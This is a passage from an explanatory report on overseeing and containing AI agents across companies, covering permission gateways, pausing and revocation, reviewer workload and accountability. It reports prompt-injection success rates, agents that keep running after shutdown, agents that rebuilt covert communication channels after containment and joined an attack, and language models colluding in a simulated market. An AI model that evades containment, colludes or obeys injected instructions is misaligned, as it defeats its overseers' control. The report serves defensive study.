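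The running total behind a shared spending cap also has to allow for payments whose outcome is unknown. If a payment request times out, the money may or may not have left the account. Zhou and Zhang recommend treating the amount as possibly spent until the payment service confirms what happened. Each retry should carry the same identifier as the original request, so that the service can recognise a duplicate. This is harder with agents than with ordinary software, because an agent may change the order slightly or switch to another tool after a timeout, and the service may then treat the retry as a new purchase.

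### Checking every tool call outside the model

An instruction in a prompt makes a forbidden action less likely, but other text that the model reads can outweigh it. A check outside the model, such as Pan and Hou's gateway, blocks any call that breaks a rule, whatever the model has read. This works only if the agent has no other route to the tools.

Models relied on to limit their own use of permissions often fail under attack. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models in two agent designs, and carefully crafted attacks succeeded in an average of 90.55% of cases with one design and 79.05% with the other.

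In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) propose rules that cover both which tool an agent calls and the values it passes to that tool. For example, a rule might let an agent send Slack messages, but only to the user's own account. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an error, so the agent can carry on with the rest of the task. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would allow anything that the old ones did not. Narrower rules take effect automatically, while broader ones, which made up only 6% of the updates in the tests, need approval.

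Shi and colleagues tested Progent against attacks that hide instructions in emails, web pages and other material that an agent reads. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These results come from a setting that approved every broader rule automatically. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. On ASB, defences that only changed the prompt, such as telling the agent to disregard other commands, were ineffective.

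Most of these tests used the older GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted more attacks on its own, so Progent had fewer left to block, but it still reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. In a system with one coordinator and six sub-agents, Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

A rule can catch only what it describes. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks of this kind. With one of the models tested, the checks reduced the success rate of attacks on banking tasks from 46.5% to zero, by the benchmark's measure. But some payments prompted by attackers still went through, because the rules permitted payments to payees the user already knew. A rule against orders with no stated unit of sale would have prevented the retailer's loss, but only if someone at the retailer had thought to write it.

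Lists of forbidden actions are especially easy to get around. Rashidi cites a test in which 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass. A list of permitted actions is safer because it blocks anything its author didn't think of, but that will include some legitimate work.

### Pausing and cancelling

Pausing an agent to review one action may not stop its other actions, though the reviewer would reasonably expect nothing to happen until they decide. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six popular frameworks for building agents, five of which can hold an action for approval. In all five, holding one action did not hold another that the agent had started in the same step. If an agent requests approval for a purchase and emails the seller in the same step, the email goes out during the pause, and rejecting the purchase cannot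 recall it.

Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows on one of the frameworks, LangGraph, and found that the pause in effect began at the end of the current step. All 577 actions running in the same step as the pause went ahead, while none of the 694 due later did.

How often an action gets through during a pause depends on whether models start several actions together. It happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models, on tasks that Khan wrote to make it possible. It did not happen in more natural customer-service tasks, where the models made changes one at a time.

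Resuming or cancelling a run can also go wrong. LangGraph restarts an interrupted step from the beginning, so a payment made earlier in that step can go through twice. Khan found that in all six frameworks, a tool could complete its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. The protocols between agents don't guarantee cancellation either. Under A2A, an agent tries to cancel but may not succeed, and under MCP the recipient may ignore the request, as Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) note in *Airlock*.

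Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every outside action must pass through. It holds actions during a pause, discards rejected ones, detects repeats and blocks anything that arrives after a cancellation. The gate blocked every fault found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. It blocked no legitimate changes in the customer-service tasks. Like Progent, it can only block actions that go through it.

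### Why sub-agents can outlive their orchestrator

Sub-agents can keep running after their orchestrator is stopped, because they may be separate programs, perhaps on other computers, that already have their instructions and credentials. They may not need the orchestrator again until they have a result to return. Some developers want this, because it lets a user close a window without losing work. In *Prime Agent* (2026), for example, a background service runs all the agents and keeps them going when the user's program disconnects.

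Recursive shutdown passes the stop command down the chain of agents. The orchestrator signals its sub-agents, they signal theirs, and each confirms when it has stopped. A crashed agent can't pass the command on, so it is safer for the platform to keep its own list of which agent started which. Tools can also delay a shutdown. *Agentao* (2026) describes software that can cancel background sub-agents and passes cancellations on to tools, but only to tools that support them.

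Automatic expiry stops agents even if a shutdown command never reaches them. *AnovaX* (2026), a voice assistant, gives every sub-agent a time limit of at most 60 seconds and checks twice a second for any that have exceeded it. That is long enough to carry out a voice command. For longer tasks, such as negotiating with a supplier over several days, the orchestrator can renew the limit at intervals. If it stops renewing the limit, its sub-agents shut down soon afterwards.

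An agent's work can continue after its program has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, withdraws the agent's token and sees the program exit. All three steps succeed, but another worker can still pick up the message and finalize the reservation.

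Zhu and Wang propose putting a barrier wherever an action takes effect, such as at the payment service, to refuse any action that relies on withdrawn authority. They would also account for every message still in transit. If a provider cannot confirm that it has stopped, their system reports the outcome as unknown. In scripted tests, three runs without the barrier accepted a late action, and four runs with the barrier rejected one.

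A shutdown also achieves little if new agents start with the same access. Zhan and colleagues give an example from the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI had intended to isolate its agents from one another, but they were exchanging messages through a shared software repository. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another channel. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 then joined the attack. The intrusion was therefore both a multi-agent failure and a containment failure.

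### Withdrawing one link

Shutting down everything below an orchestrator causes a different problem when a sub-agent also works for another agent. Suppose the retailer's ordering agent and restocking agent both delegate to the same price-checking agent, which uses a currency agent. The retailer then withdraws the link between the ordering agent and the price-checking agent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent should keep its access as long as at least one valid path of delegations still leads to it from the principal. If G is the graph of delegations, e is the withdrawn link and reach(G) is the set of agents that the principal's authority can reach, the agents that lose access are

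reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

that is, those that the authority reached before the withdrawal but not after it. In this example, it reaches all four agents both before and after, so nobody loses access. The price-checking agent keeps its access, but only through the restocking agent.

| Links withdrawn | Remaining path to the price-checking agent | Agents that lose access |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering → price-checking | Retailer → restocking → price-checking | None |
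| Restocking → price-checking | Retailer → ordering → price-checking | None |
| Both | None | Price-checking and currency |

A simple cascade, which cuts off everything below the withdrawn link, would have disabled the price-checking and currency agents in the first case and interrupted the restocking. Software cannot work out each withdrawal separately and combine the answers, because withdrawals that cut off no agents individually can cut off some together, as the two agents in the third row show. On random graphs, combining separate answers missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

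Liu and colleagues replayed withdrawals in LangGraph workflows that they had set up. In all 320 cases where a shared agent had another valid path, their rule preserved the agent's access and the cascade removed it. That result follows almost directly from how the two methods are defined. Better evidence that the problem matters comes from outside applications, where 31 of 47 workflow graphs contained a step with more than one parent, although a step is not always a separate agent. The replays also showed that withdrawal can reach too few agents. When a company withdrew access only from agents in its own records, it missed every affected agent at another company.

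The rule must apply to each permission separately. If the ordering agent had granted permission to pay and the restocking agent only permission to search, the price-checking agent should still be able to search, but not pay, after the ordering agent's link is withdrawn. Zhu and Wang add that work begun under the withdrawn link must stop or be explicitly transferred to the remaining authority. Otherwise, the price-checking agent could finish the ordering agent's job using the restocking agent's permission. The rule also assumes that either orchestrator's approval is enough. If the retailer required both, losing one link should end the access.

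### How long a withdrawn permission lasts

VERA's rule determines who should lose access, but not how soon. If a service checks only a token's signature and expiry time, a token issued just before the withdrawal keeps working for its whole life. When tokens last T minutes, the longest a withdrawn permission can stay usable is therefore T minutes, provided that the issuer stops renewing it immediately. If news of the withdrawal takes δ minutes to reach the issuer, the maximum is T + δ. An agent that acts v times a minute could then take up to

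v(T + δ)

further actions, the quantity that Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for. At two actions a minute and with a one-minute delay, this comes to 122 actions for a 60-minute token and 12 for a five-minute token.

The calculation assumes that a token passed to another agent expires no later than the original. If each of three agents in a chain could issue a new token valid for T minutes, the permission could last for nearly 3T minutes.

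Short-lived tokens slow agents down and make them less reliable. A thousand agents need about 1,000 renewals an hour with 60-minute tokens and 12,000 with five-minute tokens, and each renewal adds a delay. With five-minute tokens, all the agents would also have to stop if the authorisation server failed for more than five minutes. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers five-minute tokens workable for quick transactions. It finds that having the service check online whether a token is still valid is usually worth the extra delay. A sensible compromise is for the service to check online before payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, and to rely on short-lived tokens for the rest.

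Limiting the number of times a permission can be used can help with very fast agents. In one scenario in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), an agent takes 100 actions in each tick of a simulated clock. After its permission is withdrawn, a token that lasts 60 ticks would allow up to 6,000 more actions, whereas a token limited to 50 uses would allow at most 50. A slow agent could hold unused permissions for months, though, so a use limit should come with an expiry date.

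### Rollback and actions that cannot be undone

Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state. It works well for files and databases that the operator controls, and Rashidi describes a system that rolls back in a few milliseconds by saving only what has changed. But restoring the agent's state does not reverse a payment or unsend an email. An agent that restarts from an earlier point may also repeat actions it has already taken. When Zhan and colleagues used LangGraph's rollback to recover from a fault, the system redid 111 tasks and repeated 25 external actions.

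Another approach is to reverse actions individually. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system that records how to undo each change before the change takes effect, so that software can later undo changes in the right order. Many actions can't be fully reversed. The retailer could return its surplus units only if the seller agreed, and confidential information can't be recalled once another company has read it. Such actions need the strictest limits in advance. Pan and Hou's gateway, for example, supports dry runs, which show what an action would do without carrying it out.

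### When stopping does harm

Stopping an agent abruptly can leave a task in a worse state than finishing it or never starting it. If the checkout agent stops after paying but before sending the delivery address, the retailer has paid for goods that may never arrive. If it stops before recording the payment, a replacement agent may pay again. Other agents may also continue as if nothing had happened. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system that counts a cancelled subtask as settled, so later subtasks go ahead without its result unless the orchestrator revises the plan.

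A safer way to shut down an agent is to block new actions immediately, let those already under way reach a safe point, and record what is finished, unfinished and uncertain. This is the wrong choice if an action under way is itself dangerous, so an operator should decide in advance which actions may finish and which must stop at once.

Stopping too many agents also wastes good work. Zhan and colleagues compared several ways of responding to a faulty result from one agent in a seven-agent workflow. Their own system, Airlock, records which agents read which results, then uses those records to find the agents and actions that the faulty result has affected.

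| Response | Runs with no further harmful action | Median share of unaffected work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent (A2A) | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel every agent (A2A) | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Stop every affected agent (Airlock) | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Block selected actions and agents (Airlock) | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling only the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its result. Those runs used scripted agents. In a smart-home test where language models controlled lamps and posted room announcements, Airlock also prevented every wrong action after the alert.

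In both sets of tests, the researchers told Airlock where the fault had started, which an operator would have to discover first. When the researchers increased the number of agents to 63, Airlock's central record fell up to about two minutes behind events, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided further harm. Airlock can also stop only the actions that pass through its own software, so the retailer could use it to contain a faulty order only if S and P had connected their agents to the same system.

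## Can people supervise agents that act faster than they can review?

An employee of the retailer could probably have stopped the $120,000 purchase if they had received a clear request for approval and had nothing else to attend to. Those conditions are unlikely when many agents are at work. People can supervise agents well if they review only a small share of the actions and have enough information and time to judge them. When a company provides none of this, a human supervisor adds little safety, and it is unfair to blame that person for what goes wrong.

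### Before, during and after an action

A person can supervise an agent before, during or after its actions. With prior approval, the agent waits until a person accepts or rejects its request. With monitoring, the agent continues while a person watches and can step in. In a later review, a person reads the trace, corrects what can still be corrected and changes the agent's instructions. In the retailer's case, approval could have prevented the purchase, monitoring would have given a person 33 seconds to react, and a later review could have found the missing limit but not recovered the money.

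People also do much of their supervision before an agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described setting constraints and planning with the agent as well as monitoring and reviewing it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) want more of the supervision done at this early stage. They argue that approving every action defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, while looking only at overall patterns reveals some harms too late. They propose that people instead set the agent's purposes, its limits and when it must ask a person, then revise these after inspecting what it did.

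At any of these points, a person needs an independent basis for judgement and the power to stop the action, two of the conditions listed in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026). The need for an independent basis is easy to overlook. If the checkout agent had asked "Buy 1,000 at $12?", the employee would have checked the order against a description that already lacked the case size.

### How many requests one person can handle

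Suppose a company runs 20 agents and each takes 30 sensitive actions an hour. If every action needs approval, reviewers will receive 600 requests an hour. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request can handle 30 an hour, so the company needs at least 20 reviewers, one for every agent.

In practice it needs more, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. If a reviewer can handle μ requests an hour, λ requests arrive, and both the arrivals and the review times vary at random, the average time from a request to a decision is

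1/(μ − λ) hours.

For μ = 30, this gives:

| Requests an hour (λ) | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour |
| 30 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

If each reviewer handles 24 requests, the company needs 25 reviewers for its 20 agents. Having them share one queue cuts the average time per request from ten minutes to just over two, nearly all of it spent on the review, but the company still has to employ more reviewers than it has agents.

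The formula assumes that agents keep sending requests while earlier ones wait. If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer, the queue can never exceed 20 requests, but the agents slow down to the reviewer's pace. With one reviewer, each agent would average 1.5 actions an hour instead of 30.

Two minutes may also be too short. In a test reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people took nearly four minutes on average to judge whether an agent had answered a question correctly. At that speed, 600 requests an hour would take at least 40 reviewers. A single reviewer handling all 600 would have six seconds for each. *Queue & AI* (2026) models how careful reviewers delay everyone else's requests. This delay puts reviewers under pressure to check less.

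Few people seem willing to supervise close to 20 agents. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people running several coding agents at once, participants felt comfortable supervising an average of 2.6 agents with the comparison setup and 4.0 with a tool designed to help them.

### What reviewers miss

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. Approval fatigue occurs when a person gets so many requests that they pay less attention and click "allow" out of habit. Both can let a bad action through, but they need different remedies because a reviewer who isn't tired can still trust the agent too much.

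Many errors remain even when people have few actions to review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

| How people supervised the assistant | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
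|---|---|---|
| Approved or rejected every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Decided only the actions that a model had flagged | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each, and 18 requests are too few to tire most people. Some approvals were probably deliberate. For example, 88% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which carries little risk. But 35% let it read private messages it had no reason to open.

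The third group's results weaken the case for moving supervision to before the run. These participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They felt no less in control than the other groups. Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Still, the experiment suggests that rules set in advance protect people only if they contain actual limits, such as the retailer's $15,000.

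People with relevant skills also miss errors that nothing flags. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%), and in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

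Evidence from everyday use also suggests that people struggle to review agents' actions, but it doesn't show how often review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched off approval requests, often because a session could produce hundreds. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when short of time. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce it deliberately.

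Automation bias is stronger in some settings than in others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy West Point had about 61% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy tasks. The review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts in their own field, whereas many of the nine used online workers with nothing at stake. A company's own reviewers may therefore do better than volunteers in an experiment, although even the advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed 43% of the hidden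 defects.

Supervision can also work well. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected. However, eight participants had to switch between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. These studies suggest that people react fairly well to something visibly odd but are poor at noticing what is missing. For example, an employee would be much more likely to notice a total of $120,000 than a missing case size.

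### Which remedies help

Sorting actions by risk can make the load manageable without hiring a reviewer for every agent. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending irreversible, unusual or high-impact ones to people. For one reviewer handling 24 requests an hour to keep up, the rules would have to settle 96% of the 600 requests.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses modelling to show that this can be safer than reviewing everything. Suppose 10 of the 600 actions are harmful. An overloaded reviewer who checks all 600 and catches 40% of the harmful ones stops four. If a filter passes on only 24 actions, including eight harmful ones, an attentive reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful actions they see stops about seven. But if the filter finds only four harmful actions, the reviewer stops fewer than four, and nobody sees the other six.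 In Yan's experiment, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions and cut the requests from 18 to 10, but people blocked no more of the unrequested actions. Cutting requests probably helps most when the original load was heavy.

A limit on each reviewer's load protects the time available for each decision. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking how long requests wait, how quickly reviewers decide and how often they reject something. When the load exceeds the limit, the company should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. A limit alone does not stop a backlog, so the company has to be willing to let its agents wait. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows this in a model of a reviewing institution, where the backlog grows by 10 minutes an hour if 70 minutes of review work arrive every hour and the limit is 60.

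A company can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors among the real requests and counting how many they catch, after making sure that approving one has no effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this, along with rotating reviewers between tasks and not letting anyone approve work they benefit from. The test needs a fairly large number of planted errors, because a reviewer who catches 18 of 20 may have a true catch rate anywhere between about 70% and 97%.

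It is less clear that planted errors keep people attentive. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and an obvious failure is not the same as a planted error. If attention does fade that quickly, a company would have to plant errors so often that they would noticeably add to reviewers' workload.

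AI tools can help people read traces faster, but may not help them judge the agent's work more accurately. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. In a test with 12 people, participants took 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer, compared with 271 using an ordinary display. Overall accuracy was 77%, against 73% with the ordinary display, too small a difference to mean much in a study of this size. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The new display put a green check mark beside any requirement that the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was wrong.

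A summary based on the agent's own account repeats the agent's mistakes. Taking the important facts from separate records would be safer. For the retailer's purchase, the request could show the $15,000 limit from the original instruction, the $120,000 total from the payment service and the unit of sale from the seller's listing. The employee could then compare these three facts in a few seconds without reading a trace.

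### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

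An approval button makes it easy to blame the person who pressed it. Suppose the retailer had given one employee all 600 requests an hour, and the employee had approved "Buy 1,000 at $12?" after six seconds. The log would show that a named person authorised the purchase, but not that the request left out the case size or that the employee could not have read the requests properly without stopping the business. Disciplining the employee would not fix the incomplete request or the unmanageable workload.

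Whether it is fair to blame a supervisor therefore depends on the conditions they worked under. Someone who had two minutes, saw a $120,000 total beside a $15,000 limit and approved it anyway is hard to excuse. The company can use its own figures on load and decision times to check those conditions, which is another reason to collect them. Legal duties of human oversight raise similar questions about what a supervisor must be able to understand and do.

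### The Accountability Horizon theorem

A theorem from April 2026 appears to show that the problem goes deeper than badly designed jobs. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, model a group of people and AI agents who influence one another, and ask whether responsibility for an outcome can be divided among them under four rules:

- Only those whose actions affected the outcome can bear responsibility for it.
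- Nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- At least one participant bears more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies if the group contains a loop of influence with at least one person and one AI agent in it, as when an employee corrects an agent, the agent adapts and the employee reacts to the result. The agents in such loops must also be highly autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure this by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how much of an agent's behaviour falls outside what its supervisor would approve, and how far the information behind it is independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest result among these agents and n the number of participants in the smallest loop. The four rules conflict when

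Λ > 1 − 1/n.

The proof considers an outcome that arises only from the loop. The first rule allows only the loop's n members to bear responsibility for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because each depends on agents whose behaviour is partly unpredictable. The second rule therefore limits their combined share to n(1 − Λ), which is less than 100% when Λ is above the threshold. With three members and Λ = 0.7, each can bear at most 30%, so at least 10% of the responsibility is unassigned. More audits or oversight boards don't change this unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy.

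The theorem does not cover most of the organisations that Tibebu and Shemtaga use as examples. In their model of a hospital, Λ is 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.667. A trading firm reaches 0.621 and crosses the threshold only with more autonomous agents. A legislature has no loop, because officials review the AI systems' output without feeding anything back. Tibebu and Shemtaga assumed all these values rather than measuring them. Their simulations of 3,000 groups confirm that their software follows the formula, but not that the formula describes real companies.

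The second rule is harder to accept, because a driver who runs a red light when the chance of a collision is 5% could bear at most 5% of the responsibility for the crash. The shares would then fail to add up to 100% even though no AI was involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga state that a fair division always exists below the threshold, but this also assumes that the participants' chances of foreseeing the outcome total at least 100%, and for rare accidents they usually total less.

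The proof also has a doubtful step, which assumes that a limit on what participants know about an agent's behaviour limits how probable they can judge an outcome to be. If an agent's orders went wrong 95% of the time, a supervisor who knew only that rate, and nothing about today's order, could still foresee its failure with 95% probability. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that autonomy as such makes accountability impossible.

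The model also lets AI agents bear shares of responsibility but leaves out the companies that run them. The shares could add up to 100% with most of the responsibility assigned to software that cannot explain its actions or pay damages. In real organisations, the employer is usually responsible for what happens under its authority, whichever employee or program was involved.

Tibebu and Shemtaga still draw one useful consequence, which expresses the idea of a moral crumple zone mathematically. A company can always make the shares of responsibility add up by naming one human overseer, but this breaks the first two rules if that person could not have affected the outcome.

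### Answering for a role

Reid and colleagues point out that accountability can attach to roles assigned in advance, such as the owner of a system or the person in charge of a control. Someone can then be held accountable before anyone identifies who caused the failure. The retailer could make one manager answerable for its ordering agent before the agent places any orders.

Baum and colleagues explain why this can be fair even when the manager did not foresee the failure. A driver's role carries a duty to guard against collisions, and a surgeon's role carries a duty to guard against harm during an operation. Someone who puts an agent to work takes on a similar duty. When something goes wrong, the question is whether that person set suitable limits, inspected the results and corrected the instructions, not whether they could have predicted a particular order. They must answer for the outcome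 regardless of fault, because they could have taken precautions earlier.

This rejects the theorem's second rule, which ties responsibility to foreseeing the specific outcome. A manager at the retailer could easily have foreseen that an agent with access to the payment account would sometimes order the wrong quantity, even though nobody there could have predicted a purchase of 1,000 cases that morning.

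Answering for something is also different from being guilty of it. *No One to Blame* (2026) quotes the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them. A manager who took every reasonable precaution still owes that explanation, but may deserve no punishment after giving it.

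Assigning the role badly would recreate the crumple zone. If the retailer made the employee with 600 requests an hour answerable for every purchase, that would be unfair even though the role was assigned in advance. The role should go to whoever decides how many agents run, which actions need approval and how many reviewers there are, and that person needs the authority to stop the agents. Baum and colleagues add that if nobody can supervise a system properly, the company should not yet deploy it. They also expect several people to have duties at once. The overseer must supervise, the deployer must appoint someone competent, and the provider must supply a system that people can actually oversee.

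The retailer can assign these roles only to its own staff. It can name a manager to answer for the missing spending limit, but it cannot appoint anyone at Company S to answer for the missing case size.

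## How can agents be governed when no single organisation runs them all?

The retailer can get information or action from Company S and Company P only if they choose to cooperate or an agreement requires it. A marketplace with an operator that enforces common rules can restore much of the control that each company gives up. On the open internet, companies have to rely instead on registries, certificates, reputation scores and deposits, and the first large system of this kind is very easy to manipulate.

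### What a company loses

A company whose agent deals with another company's agent cannot read the other company's logs or switch off the other agent. The retailer also cannot test the three agents together. It could test against a stand-in for S's agent, but the test would not reveal the problem if the stand-in always stated the case size.

A company may correct its agent's instructions too late to prevent a deal. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the buyer realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its own system. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If both agents belonged to one company, a manager could cancel the order. Here the seller has a deal, and the buyer must use the marketplace's dispute process.

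### Shared systems outside the agents

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose building the missing infrastructure outside the agents themselves. They compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras, which affect everyone on the road, whereas driver training changes the individual driver. The infrastructure would have three functions.

| Function | Proposed systems | Possible use in the retailer's purchase |
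|---|---|---|
| Attribute actions and information | Links between agents and legal identities, certificates, agent identifiers | Show that Company P answers for the checkout agent |
| Shape interactions | Separate channels for agents, points where a person can step in, communication protocols, commitment devices | Hold the payment until both sides confirm the unit of sale |
| Detect and remedy harm | Incident reports, rollbacks | Cancel the order before the seller ships 1,000 cases |

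A separate channel for agents would let a website shut them out during an attack while still serving people. Agents have less reason to use such a channel once they can handle ordinary web pages, so Chan and colleagues thought in 2025 that establishing these channels might be urgent.

A commitment device makes a promise enforceable. In escrow, for example, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Software can do the same automatically, but only if it can check that the condition has been met. In this case, it would need reliable information about what the delivery contains.

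A rollback would have saved the retailer most of its $90,000. Sellers may resist rollbacks, because they can't plan stock if agents' orders keep being reversed. Companies would also have less reason to prevent mistakes if somebody else paid to undo them. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks as a kind of insurance, with a premium and a deductible.

The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Some parts, such as human oversight, help a company even if no others adopt them, but identifiers and communication protocols help only when other companies recognise them, which is the main reason to write them into an agreement.

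### What an agreement has to settle

Reid and colleagues assign each safeguard to whoever is in a position to operate it. For companies that share rules, the division looks roughly like this:

| Matter | The agreement | The operator of the shared system | Each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Defines terms such as "place order" | Rejects messages that lack required fields | Checks what its agent sends |
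| Admission | Sets standards of conduct and requires joint tests | Provides a test environment | Enters its agent in the tests |
| Evidence | Requires companies to share records | Runs a common identity system and a tamper-evident log | Signs the records of its own agents |
| Suspension | States the grounds | Slows, pauses or excludes agents | Withdraws a faulty agent |
| Disputes | Names an arbitrator and sets cancellation periods | Delays completion of large deals | Requires human approval for large commitments |

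A common message format would have prevented the purchasing error only if the agreement also defined "quantity". Reid and colleagues also recommend that both agents send a structured statement of the terms before they commit. If that statement had a field for the unit of measure, the retailer's would have listed 1,000 units and the seller's 1,000 cases, and simple software could have caught the difference.

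Signed records let an investigator join the companies' logs. The dispute clause matters because S and P could each sincerely say that its agent did what it was supposed to do, and someone has to decide whose reading of "1,000" prevails.

For automatic pauses that protect a shared resource, Reid and colleagues want the operator to keep the thresholds secret, so that agents cannot stay just below them. But a company will find it hard to contest a suspension under a rule it has never seen. One solution would be an arbitrator with access to the thresholds.

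### What an operator can monitor

The operator can notice patterns that no single company sees. Suppose an energy supplier cuts its price slightly and thousands of shopping agents switch to it. The rush leads the supplier to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest supplier, where the same thing happens. Each agent is doing its job, but only someone with a view of the whole market can see the cycle and slow it down, much as stock exchanges pause trading.

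*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an operator can also deter collusion. In the simulation, two language models ran competing firms that repeatedly chose how much of several products to make. The firms could avoid competing by each specialising in a different product. The study ran three versions of the market, 90 times each. The first had no rules, and the second added a written ban on collusion to the models' prompts. In the third, software monitored the public market data and issued warnings, fines and suspensions.

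| Version | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 100%. Over the 90 runs, the software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. The written ban had little effect, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, average collusion was higher with the ban than without it.

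The experiment may overstate the improvement, because the software penalised the same two features, high concentration and specialisation, that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to measure collusion. The firms clearly learned to avoid the pattern that cost them money, but they may have found other ways to collude. The operator could also see every decision and fine either firm immediately, which few real marketplaces can do. Still, the experiment is fairly good evidence that a marketplace should not rely on a clause in its terms of use to prevent collusion.

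### How far card networks are a model

Card networks show that competing companies can follow common rules. The cardholder's bank and the merchant's bank use the same message formats and dispute procedure, even if they have never dealt with each other. The networks have begun to admit agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks recognise that an agent made a purchase, according to Reid and colleagues.

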